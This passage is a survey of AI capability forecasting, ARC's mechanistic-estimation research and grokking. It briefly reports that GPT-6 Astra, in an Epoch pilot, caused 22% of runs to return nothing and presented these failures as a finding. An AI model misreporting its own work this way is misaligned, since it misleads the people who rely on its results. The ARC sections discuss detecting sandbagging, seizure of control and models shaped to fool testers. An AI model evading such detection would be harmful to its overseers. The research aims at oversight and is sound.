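The form of the equation is also in doubt. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* found that a flexible statistical fit with no fixed formula matched the measurements better. When the paper fitted the effect of data separately for each model size, the exponents ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, although the formula has only one. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) links the difficulty of estimating these laws to the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for cases where quite different models fit the same data about equally well. The advice on splitting a budget has held up better than the equation behind it. The flexible fit gave roughly the same best split, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*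 found that the main results hold despite sizeable errors in the recorded model sizes. Theorists still disagree about why the loss should follow a power law at all.

### Whether abilities arrive suddenly

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) calls loss an imperfect proxy for performance on language tasks. Loss could in principle fall smoothly while a model's abilities change abruptly.

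In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected apparent examples of emergent abilities. They defined these as abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have, so that nobody could have predicted them by extending the smaller models' results. In one example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion weights, and then improved sharply. For LaMDA, a Google model family, the jump came at 68 billion weights.

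Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, arguing that many jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets each digit right independently with probability p. The chance of a fully correct answer is p⁵. As p rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and 97%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 17%, 59% and 86%. All-or-nothing scoring can therefore make steady improvement look like a sudden leap. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with size. They also generated more test questions and found that small models that had scored zero on a short test had low but above-chance accuracy. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the apparent cases of emergence occurred under two scoring rules,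 both all-or-nothing.

Wei and colleagues had already noted that strict scoring can hide gradual progress. Schaeffer's result does not settle the practical disagreement, because someone who relies on a model for sums needs whole answers to be right. Partial credit helps forecasters only if they know in advance which smooth measure to follow and how it translates into correct answers. In the example, the chance that the whole answer is right is p⁵ only because the digits were independent.

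Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well on a task. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a particular value, even when the researchers scored answers on a continuous measure. The result supports forecasting abilities from loss and suggests that scoring rules do not account for every jump in performance. But a forecaster still has to find the threshold, and cannot locate it from a series of models whose losses are all above it.

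OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes how the developers correctly predicted the model's success rate on a set of programming problems by extending results from models that had used at most a thousandth as much computing power. They could not predict every ability this way. In a task called hindsight neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was wise when it was made, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse on this task as they grew, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling. Extending that trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did well.

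Average performance over many tasks is easier to predict than performance on a single task. In 2024, Samir Gadre and colleagues forecast the average error of two language models across a set of tasks, using experiments that took a twentieth of the computing power. Their method predicted loss from model size and the amount of training data, then used a second fitted curve to predict error from loss. Jumps on individual tasks tend to cancel out in such an average, so these forecasts are more useful for comparing two training plans than for predicting a particular skill.

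### Time horizons

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do in a year or two mostly use trends over time instead of trends over model size. These trends combine the effects of bigger models, better training methods and everything else that developers changed between releases. The best-known example comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

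*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, the researchers first pay skilled people to do most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take a kind of average of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. The researchers fit an S-shaped logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

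P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes people a time t, h is the 50% horizon and k is how steeply success falls off with length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. If k were 0.9, its chance of success would reach 80% only on tasks of about 29 minutes.

The curve describes an average, and individual tasks vary widely around it. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks of similar length can therefore differ greatly in difficulty for a model.

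METR found that horizons had grown exponentially since 2019, and that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejects a curve that levels off because it has seen no sign of levelling, and because a small change in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling. This is reasonable for describing past growth, but it means the fit cannot be used to predict a slowdown before one begins.

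In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks and recalculated. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR attributes the shift to new tasks that probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones. The change has a large effect on forecasts. A two-hour horizon that doubles every 109 days reaches about 20 hours after one year and 200 after two. If it doubles every 89 days, it reaches about 34 hours after one year and 590 after two.

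By early 2026, METR had too few tasks hard enough to test the most capable models. It estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. At 80% success, Mythos Preview's estimated horizon was about four hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's more recent evaluations, which point to rapid progress in abilities useful for AI research and growing difficulty in measuring them.

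The slope of a trend can also change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which found that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks most of the acceleration probably came from AI systems doing AI research, while the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think faster spending accounts for much of it. The trend line looks the same under both explanations, but they imply different futures because spending may run into limits that automated research would not.

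### Where the averages stop

The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research group Epoch AI, condenses results further by combining many benchmarks into a single score. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives each benchmark a difficulty and each model an ability, then adjusts both until the gap between them best reproduces the benchmark scores. This allows comparisons between models that were not tested on the same benchmarks. The method works best when models that do well on one benchmark also do well on others.

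Models with nearly the same overall score can have different strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics, but Fable led on software engineering by 167 to 164.

Epoch AI also gave the leading models its own work, such as planning a research project or designing a chart, and graded the output by hand against what it expects of employees. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 each met 65% of the requirements on average, in line with their close index scores. They did not take this to mean that the work was two-thirds of the way to being automated, because the models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every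 output. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on Epoch's tasks. None of these newer models met the employee standard either, including the two at the top of the index. The tasks came from one organisation's work and its own staff graded the output, so the result may not carry over to other jobs. Still, a buyer who looked only at the index could learn which models lead, but not that their work would fall short of what this employer accepts.

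Success on real work also depends heavily on the kind of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents inside the company succeeded on 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March, so success rates are rising outside benchmarks too. But the agents' success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

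Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to dispute the forecasts. Among the models METR measured, each doubling of the 80% time horizon, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, went with a gain of about five index points. By that rule, the four-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 162, corresponds to a horizon about 1.7 times as long. Naam calculates that the real horizons are about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, and that forecasts from this rule overstate them by factors of 33 and 41.

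Part of that gap is expected. METR's two-hour task is one that would take two hours for a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and an expert who does might need a tenth of the time. Its tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic grading, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier work. Naam also had to adjust OpenAI's figures for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. But even after a tenfold allowance, a factor of three or four remains unexplained, and Naam finds that real task lengths at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If that is right, a few more doublings will not close the gap.

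Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the more basic difficulty that no measure of AI ability has a true scale. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but nobody knows whether a step from 160 to 165 on an index is the same amount of improvement as one from 100 to 105. Whether a trend looks linear or exponential may therefore depend partly on the scale the index's designers chose. Forecasters can still predict next year's score on the same test, but this difficulty undermines claims that AI itself is improving at a constant or accelerating rate.

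All of these methods extrapolate from earlier measurements. Developers have these measurements for loss and popular benchmarks, and they could collect them for eight-digit addition by testing a range of smaller models. A regulator worried about a dangerous ability that no model has yet shown has only scores of zero to extrapolate from, and no scores exist for abilities that nobody has thought to test.

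## Explanations as calculations that must match sampling

Testing a finished model on random inputs, like extending a curve, can miss a dangerous behaviour if it is so rare that it never turns up. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), who work on the theory of keeping AI systems aligned with what people want, think the solution is to calculate from the weights. They define an explanation of a network as a calculation that deduces its average behaviour, such as how often it answers correctly. The explanation is good if its result is at least as accurate as an average over random inputs that uses the same amount of computing. ARC calls such a result a mechanistic estimate.

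ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes the intended use of these explanations. A "catastrophe detector" would return 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other, and developers would train the model to lower the detector's average. To do that, they need to know the average, but if a catastrophe happens on one input in a billion, a million random inputs will almost certainly include none.

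### Three conditions, each one in a million

Suppose a researcher looks inside the detector and finds that it returns 1 only when three conditions hold at once. Suppose also that the structure of the model and its inputs makes the conditions independent, and that each holds on one input in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ samples to find one. The researcher can instead estimate the probability of each condition separately, using about a million samples for each, and multiply the three estimates. The result is rough, since a million samples contain a one-in-a-million event about once on average. Ten times as many samples would reduce the error on each factor to about 30%.

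The saving comes entirely from knowing the structure, so the estimate is only as reliable as that knowledge. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is that, for every kind of network, there is a method that takes the weights and a short description of the network's structure and estimates the average output at least as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation.

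In symbols, let M_θ(x) be the output of a network with architecture M and weights θ on the input x. Averaging 1/ε² random inputs costs 1/ε² runs of the network and has an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. With ε = 0.01, that means 10,000 runs and a typical error of a hundredth of a standard deviation. In ARC's first version, every architecture has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π no longer than some constant multiple of θ, such that for every ε

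time(G) ≤ constant × (1/ε²) × time(M_θ),

(G(θ, π, ε) − E_x[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² Var_x[M_θ(x)],

and G is mechanistic, which loosely means that it deduces the average from the network's structure.

This version fails, as ARC points out, because π can simply be the answer. Someone writes down the true average, G copies it out, and both inequalities hold although nobody has explained anything. ARC's repair gives the network a second input c, the context, so that each value of c has its own average:

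E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

The explanation π has to be fixed before c is drawn at random. If c is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ different averages, too many to list in π even for a network with a trillion weights. So π has to contain information that lets G compute the average for a c drawn later.

ARC uses a circuit with 100 binary inputs to illustrate why a calculation should be able to match sampling. A naive calculation predicts that the circuit outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the gap. ARC argues that, over so many possible inputs, the gap is too big to be an accident, so there must be a reason for it that π can include. Some gates might share inputs, which would make their outputs correlated. Or only the first ten inputs might matter, and the circuit might happen to return 1 on 49% of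 their 1,024 combinations. In that case π contains only the fact that ten inputs matter, and G checks the combinations. If G has time to check just 512 of them, its error will be only a little smaller than sampling's, which is why ARC claims only that calculation can match sampling in general. It expects calculation to do much better on trained networks because they have more structure.

According to the principle, an explanation exists, but it is useful only to someone who can find it. In a stronger version, called "train and explain", a second algorithm tracks training and builds up π alongside the weights, taking about as long as training itself. Together, the two would need roughly twice as much computation as training alone.

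### A network with ten weights

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) presents a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, as test cases for understanding networks fully. The networks in the family ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They read the numbers one at a time and update d hidden neurons after each. For sequences of length n, they have d + d² + nd weights.

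The smallest model has d = 2 and n = 2, so it has 10 weights and only has to identify the smaller of two numbers, x₀ and x₁. ARC built a perfect version by hand. One hidden neuron holds max(0, x₁ − x₀) and the other holds max(0, x₀ − x₁). If x₀ is 3 and x₁ is 1, the neurons hold 0 and 2, and the scores for the two positions are −2 and 2. The second position has the higher score, so the model correctly picks it.

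The trained network does nearly the same. Let Δ be the score for the second position minus the score for the first, so that Δ should be positive exactly when x₀ is larger than x₁. Because the network uses ReLU and adds no constants, the plane of possible input pairs divides into six wedges that meet at the origin. Inside each wedge

Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that one can work out from the weights. In four of the wedges, Δ has the right sign everywhere even though the two coefficients differ. The other two lie around the diagonal, where x₀ = x₁, and there the sign is always right only if a₀ equals a₁. Training made them equal to about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048.

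The network therefore draws its dividing line with a slope that is off by 1/2,048, which tilts it by about 1/4,096 of a radian. The sliver of wrong answers appears on both sides of the origin, so the two slivers together cover 1/2,048 of a radian out of a full circle of 2π. ARC tests the network on pairs of independent, normally distributed numbers, and such pairs are equally likely to point in any direction. The error rate should then be

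(1/2,048) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000,

which is very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a handful of arithmetic operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to get as close.

### Counting the surprise

ARC's second, harsher test, surprise accounting, adds up the luck an explanation has to assume, measured in bits. Checking whether a weight is positive or negative adds one bit, because either sign was possible. Finding that two numbers agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ adds 11 bits. Steps that would hold for any weights, such as rescaling the neurons, add none.

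| What the explanation relies on | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the 10 weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the 4 weights between hidden neurons is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four wedges | 4 |
| Near-equal coefficients in the other two wedges, at 11 bits each | 22 |
| Error rate still unexplained afterwards | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

ARC says it fully understands a network when this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the weights. For the small network, ARC thinks 40 bits is plausibly about right, because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. It did not calculate that figure separately, so the conclusion that the network is fully understood rests partly on judgement.

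The test rules out brute force. Checking six wedges one by one takes little computation, but the number of such regions grows exponentially with a network's depth. The bits needed for the check soon outnumber the bits in the weights, and training could not have chosen more bits than the weights contain. By this standard, an exhaustive check of a deep network does not explain its behaviour, even if the resulting figure is exact.

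### From 32 weights to 432

The next network has four hidden neurons, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. Its 32 weights give too many regions for a brute-force explanation to satisfy ARC, so the researchers used approximate symmetries to treat many regions together. Their estimate roughly matches the efficiency of sampling, and they say they "more-or-less" understand the network. They also used what they learned to build a network by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

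With 16 hidden neurons and sequences of ten numbers, the network has 432 weights and is 95.3% accurate. ARC got stuck on this network, though its researchers worked out what several neurons do. One holds the largest number before the latest one, and another holds the amount by which the latest number raised that maximum. If the largest so far was 5 and the next number is 7, they hold 5 and 2. Three more neurons compare the latest number with the maximum of earlier numbers, which in two cases leaves out one of them. By generalising this idea, the researchers built a 22-neuron network that is right 99% of the time.

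This would be a respectable result in circuit research, which aims for a description that a person can follow, but ARC considers the explanation incomplete. Most of the other 11 neurons are densely connected, nobody has tracked the errors in the approximations, and above all the researchers could not use what they knew to estimate the network's 95.3% accuracy. They challenged others to estimate this accuracy as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. To keep a lucky guess from winning, they suggested averaging the error over copies of the network with noise added to the weights.

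Nobody seems to have met the challenge in public. In *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*, one reader of the announcement fitted a formula to four of the neurons. It accounts for 99.2% of the variation in their activations, but the reader called it far from a complete explanation. Another reader worked out much of how the network encodes positions. ARC asked in the same discussion whether that argument could become an estimate deduced from the weights. The replies contain further analysis but no such estimate.

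*Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) concedes that ARC still cannot produce explanations that meet its standard "even for the simplest networks", and says that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. A commenter on the post claims to have computed the 432-weight network's accuracy exactly from its weights, as 0.953019, with no difference from the sampled value. The code is in a private repository, and the published summary does not compare the method's computation with sampling's or give its errors on noisy copies of the network. The perfect match is a reason for caution, because a sampled accuracy would reliably agree with the true one to six decimal places only after about a hundred billion samples, so the "exact" figure may come from the same samples as the check. As of September 2026, ARC's blog listed no post announcing a solution.

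### Networks with random weights

ARC has done much better with untrained networks. Training starts from random weights, so ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the random case to the first step of a proof by induction. The second step would be to update the estimate each time training changes the weights.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied plain layered networks with normally distributed inputs. Their method, cumulant propagation, estimates a network's average output without running it. It carries a summary of the activations from layer to layer, starting with their averages and covariances. For example, suppose a first-layer neuron has weights 0.6 and 0.8 on two independent inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Its weighted sum has a variance of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and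 a standard formula gives the average after ReLU as 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Estimating that average from 10,000 sampled inputs would leave an error of about 0.006.

Later layers are harder because ReLU's outputs do not follow a normal distribution and the neurons are correlated. The method can add higher-order terms, called cumulants, that describe these departures from the normal distribution. If it tracks them up to order K, its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the width. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed depth and a small enough target error ε, the best version takes time proportional to n/ε², while sampling takes n²/ε². The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU.

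On networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, their best algorithms did about 1,000 times better than sampling. With four hidden layers they did between 10 and 100 times better, and with eight they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. Measured in seconds, the algorithms often did worse than sampling, which ARC attributes to code that it has made no serious attempt to optimise.

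The method's advantage over sampling was largest for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last step of the network with one that returns 1 if the value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output became the probability of exceeding 3. With the compute needed for about 5,700 samples, their method estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a relative error under 30%. Sampling with the same compute would nearly always give an estimate of zero.

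The goal is to estimate such small probabilities in trained networks, where the evidence is less favourable. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton reported tests on small language models with one to four layers. Methods that used the models' internals did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which oversamples inputs likely to trigger the event and then corrects for the oversampling, without looking inside the model.

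ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* also applies the approach to random problems outside machine learning, such as estimating the number of solutions to random logical formulas and the permanents of random matrices (the permanent is a relative of the determinant that is far harder to compute). The methods roughly matched or beat sampling on every problem except the permanents.

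To find better methods for deep networks, ARC launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge in 2026 with AIcrowd, which hosts machine-learning contests. Contestants receive the weights of a random network 256 neurons wide and must estimate its average activations. They may use any method, including sampling, though ARC said it strongly expected the best method not to use sampling. The networks had eight hidden layers in the warm-up round and 32 in the first prize round. According to *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations* (2026), by an entrant called skibidi toilet, the score is the squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget used. The budget of 2.72 × 10¹¹ operations allows roughly 65,000 runs of the network.

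The extra depth hurt ARC's own method, which AIcrowd says breaks down as networks get deeper. One contestant found that it did worse than sampling at 32 layers. Others combined analytic calculation with sampling. The entrant skibidi toilet used the fact that doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, so only the direction of the input needs averaging over. Team Puffi calculated the activations analytically up to layer nine, measured how far a sample differed from that calculation, and used the difference to correct the sampled estimate for the last layer. Both entries used the network's structure to reduce computation, but neither is the sampling-free calculation that ARC expected to win.

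ARC's method assumes that low-order cumulants matter most, but training a network can make particular high-order ones important. The estimator would then need "advice" about which to track. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Mike Winer writes that the researchers do not fully understand a single non-trivial example of this part of the plan, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

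### Proofs instead of estimates

A proof is a stricter kind of calculation from the weights. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained small transformers to output the largest of K numbers, then used computers to prove lower limits on their accuracy. They wrote 102 proof strategies and tested them on models from 151 random starts and four values of K.

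The simplest proof runs the model on every possible input. With 64 possible numbers and sequences of four, that is 64⁴, or about 17 million runs, and it gives the exact accuracy. A shorter proof handles many sequences at once. One strategy groups them by their largest number, their last number, and how many of the numbers fall short of the largest and by how much. It counts a group as correct only if the model is guaranteed to get every sequence in it right. If the prover knows nothing about how the model finds the maximum, the worst case they must assume for each group is so bad that the proof guarantees almost nothing.

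Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed both to need and to provide more understanding of the mechanism, and that a more faithful account of the mechanism led to tighter limits. This result on trained models supports ARC's idea that understanding can be scored by how much computation it saves. The task was tiny, though, and the proofs had a problem that grows with size. Every approximation leaves a small error, a proof has to allow for all the errors adding up in the worst direction, and these allowances compound. ARC's estimates avoid this by presuming that the errors are independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise, so most of them cancel, but the estimates guarantee nothing.

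### What counts as mechanistic

ARC admits that it has no formal definition of "mechanistic". This is a serious gap because the matching sampling principle would be trivially true without that word. Plain random sampling already meets the principle's time limit and, on average, its error limit.

Winer's working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose somebody wants to know what share of the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors, and finds that 520 of the 1,000 numbers they check do. Sampling gives an estimate of 52%. A mechanistic estimate starts from an argument that the share should be a half and that one number's result reveals nothing about another's. It therefore includes the 20 cases above the expected 500 and assumes an even split among the unchecked numbers, which gives 50.000002%. The rule allows the numbers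 to be chosen at random, as long as they are not treated as representative.

The second estimate assumes that the answers are independent. Winer notes that this would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed. But ARC does not require a proof. It holds that if such an assumption is false, there must be a further argument that reveals the error, and that π can supply this argument.

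The rule gives the principle some content by excluding ordinary sampling, but it does not cover every case cleanly. Winer concedes that nobody can deduce how often people ask a chatbot for homework help, so samples of the inputs are allowed even though samples of the model's behaviour are not. The justification is that training may have shaped a model to look good to its testers, while nothing has shaped the world's inputs that way. That is a reasonable ground for distrusting samples of behaviour more, but it is still a judgement about where deception could arise. Until "mechanistic" is defined, a critic cannot refute the principle with a counterexample, because ARC could dispute whether the estimator in question was mechanistic.

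### Explanations that nobody can read

ARC intends its explanations for algorithms and does not expect people to be able to read them. An explanation might be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible. Members of the project differ somewhat on whether to call this interpretability. Hilton's talk presents the matching sampling principle as a formal definition for mechanistic interpretability, AIcrowd's *problem setup* for the contest treats the two as distinct, and the AlgoZoo announcement describes ARC's approach as ambitious and mechanistic but "perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

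Christiano said that an explanation of a chess program would let someone calculate how often it beats another program from a given position, with less computing than playing the games. Nobody could learn the rules of chess by reading the explanation. If the program had a hidden tendency to play badly on purpose, the only sign would be a lower estimated chance of winning in those games, not a statement that it "isn't trying". Similarly, one could estimate the probability that an investigation of an incident would find something badly wrong, and that probability should rise sharply if the model had begun to seize control. Christiano accepts that this is far from foolproof, since a model might act in a way that no investigation would notice.

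Whether such a calculation is an explanation depends on one's account of explanation. It derives the behaviour from the weights, as Hempel required, and it should also predict behaviour under changed conditions, as Woodward requires. It fails if an explanation must improve a person's understanding. In practice, an estimator can be applied only to questions that somebody has stated precisely. A researcher reading a circuit can discover a mechanism that nobody thought to ask about, which is what a regulator worried about unknown abilities would want.

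ARC does not need to assume that people can understand what networks compute, an assumption that Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of the field requires. Christiano relies instead on two bets. The first is that every computational regularity has a good explanation, which most mathematicians and physicists believe in some form. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity, so gradient descent could do both. Christiano thinks the second bet is more likely to fail than succeed, and puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. He also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

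## Grokking: one phenomenon explained in several ways

Researchers from most of the traditions described so far have tried to explain the same effect, grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and learns to handle new ones only much later. They trained similar small networks on similar tasks, which makes their explanations easy to compare.

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers to complete tables of arithmetic. One task was division modulo 97, in which results wrap around at 97 as hours on a clock do at 12. Each number was a separate symbol, so the input didn't show that 5 comes between 4 and 6. The network trained on half of the possible equations and got nearly all of them right within 1,000 steps. It showed little sign of generalising to the other half until about step 100,000, and needed nearly a million steps to get those right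 as well. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), one researcher discovered the effect after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

The delay is puzzling because memorising the examples already brings the training loss close to zero, which leaves little gradient to change the network further.

### A circuit that adds by turning

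*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113, so that 90 + 36 gives 13. The model was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It memorised the training pairs quickly and generalised to the rest after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

The network places the numbers around a circle. For a whole number k, called a frequency, it represents the input a by the cosine and sine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and does the same for b. The attention and MLP layers then multiply these values together, which adds the angles:

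cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

The last step turns the result back by the angle wc for each candidate answer c. The score of c is a weighted sum of the resulting cosines over several frequencies:

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns. Since 113 is prime and k is smaller than 113, this happens only if a + b − c is a multiple of 113, which means c is the right answer.

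A single frequency would be enough if the network computed exactly, but it would leave almost no room for error. With k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is one too high scores cos(2π/113) = 0.9985. Choosing another frequency only changes which wrong answer comes this close. With k = 14 it is the answer 8 away, because 14 × 8 = 112, one short of a full turn. With k = 35 that same answer scores −0.99, so adding the two waves gives it about 0.01 and the right answer 2. Nanda's network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Networks that started from other random weights used a different set of three or four.

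The sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Deleting every other component from the scores lowered the loss by 70%, while deleting the five cosine frequencies made the network worse than guessing. This is stronger support than Wang and colleagues had for their indirect-object circuit, which did somewhat worse than the full model when run without the rest of the model.

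Once they knew the circuit, Nanda and colleagues could track it during training. Restricted loss measures the network's error when only the five frequencies are kept in its scores. Excluded loss measures its error on the training examples when those frequencies are removed. Until about epoch 1,400 the network memorised. From then until epoch 9,400 its accuracy on new sums stayed low, but excluded loss rose steadily, so the network was coming to rely on the circuit even for examples it had memorised. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay, a setting that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, removed what was left of the memorisation. Accuracy on new sums jumped only during this last stage, after the circuit had formed.

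The circuit therefore explains how gradual change can produce a sudden jump, but Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that it does not predict when the jump will happen. They also computed both measures using frequencies taken from the finished network, although they describe a variant that checks all 56 possible frequencies and so does not require knowing the right ones in advance.

### The clock and the pizza

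Adding angles requires multiplication, which attention can do. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, fixed the attention at a constant value and trained the network to add modulo 59. It still placed the numbers on circles, but it used them differently. Instead of adding the two angles, as in Nanda's "clock" algorithm, it averaged the two points and worked out which slice of the disc the average fell in. Zhong and colleagues call this the "pizza" algorithm. Its score for one frequency is

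|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The second factor is the clock's score. The first comes from the averaging, because two numbers on opposite sides of the circle average to a point near the centre, where the slice is hard to identify. A pizza network should therefore be less confident in a sum when its two numbers lie nearly opposite each other, and Zhong and colleagues observed this. When they isolated single circles in the network without attention, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores, while the clock formula still accounted for 75% despite describing the wrong algorithm.

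They then varied the strength of attention between none and normal. As attention grew stronger, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizzas to clocks, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. The rest arranged them in lines or more complicated curves.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and pizza algorithms both implement the same abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders under several divisors. On this view, whether the networks use one algorithm or two depends on how much detail the description includes.

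*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports a similar result for multiplication. Earlier studies had found that networks multiplying modulo a prime used nearly all frequencies, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. But every non-zero number modulo a prime is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying two of them means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the researchers sorted the numbers by exponent, they found a clean clock. This result was predictable without examining the network's internals, because Power and colleagues had pointed out in 2022 that a network that sees only abstract symbols cannot distinguish multiplication modulo a prime p from addition modulo p − 1.

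### Why training ends with circles

The circuit does not explain why training produces waves when other solutions fit the data equally well. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) derives the waves from a general principle, margin maximization. The margin is the score of the right answer minus the highest score of any wrong answer, on the example where this difference is smallest. For a broad class of networks, the solution with the lowest loss under very weak weight decay approaches the one with the largest margin for a given total weight size.

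Morwani and colleagues applied this to a network with one hidden layer whose non-linear step is squaring. A neuron has a list of weights u for the first number, a list v for the second and a list w for the answers. Averaged over all sums, its contribution to the margin is proportional to

Σⱼ û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j),

where û(j) is the strength of frequency j in the list u, and likewise for v and w. The limit on the size of the weights restricts the sum of the squared strengths. If a neuron puts everything into one frequency, with strength s in each list, it contributes s³. If it divides its weights equally between two frequencies, each strength falls to s/√2 and the total contribution is 2(s/√2)³, or about 0.71s³. Mixing frequencies wastes weight, so in the best network each neuron uses exactly one.

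The theorem also gives the exact value of the largest margin and shows that a network reaching it must use every frequency. When networks that add modulo 71 were trained with the form of weight decay that matches the theorem, each neuron had almost exactly one frequency. With ordinary weight decay and ReLU, neurons typically had about 90% of their strength in one frequency.

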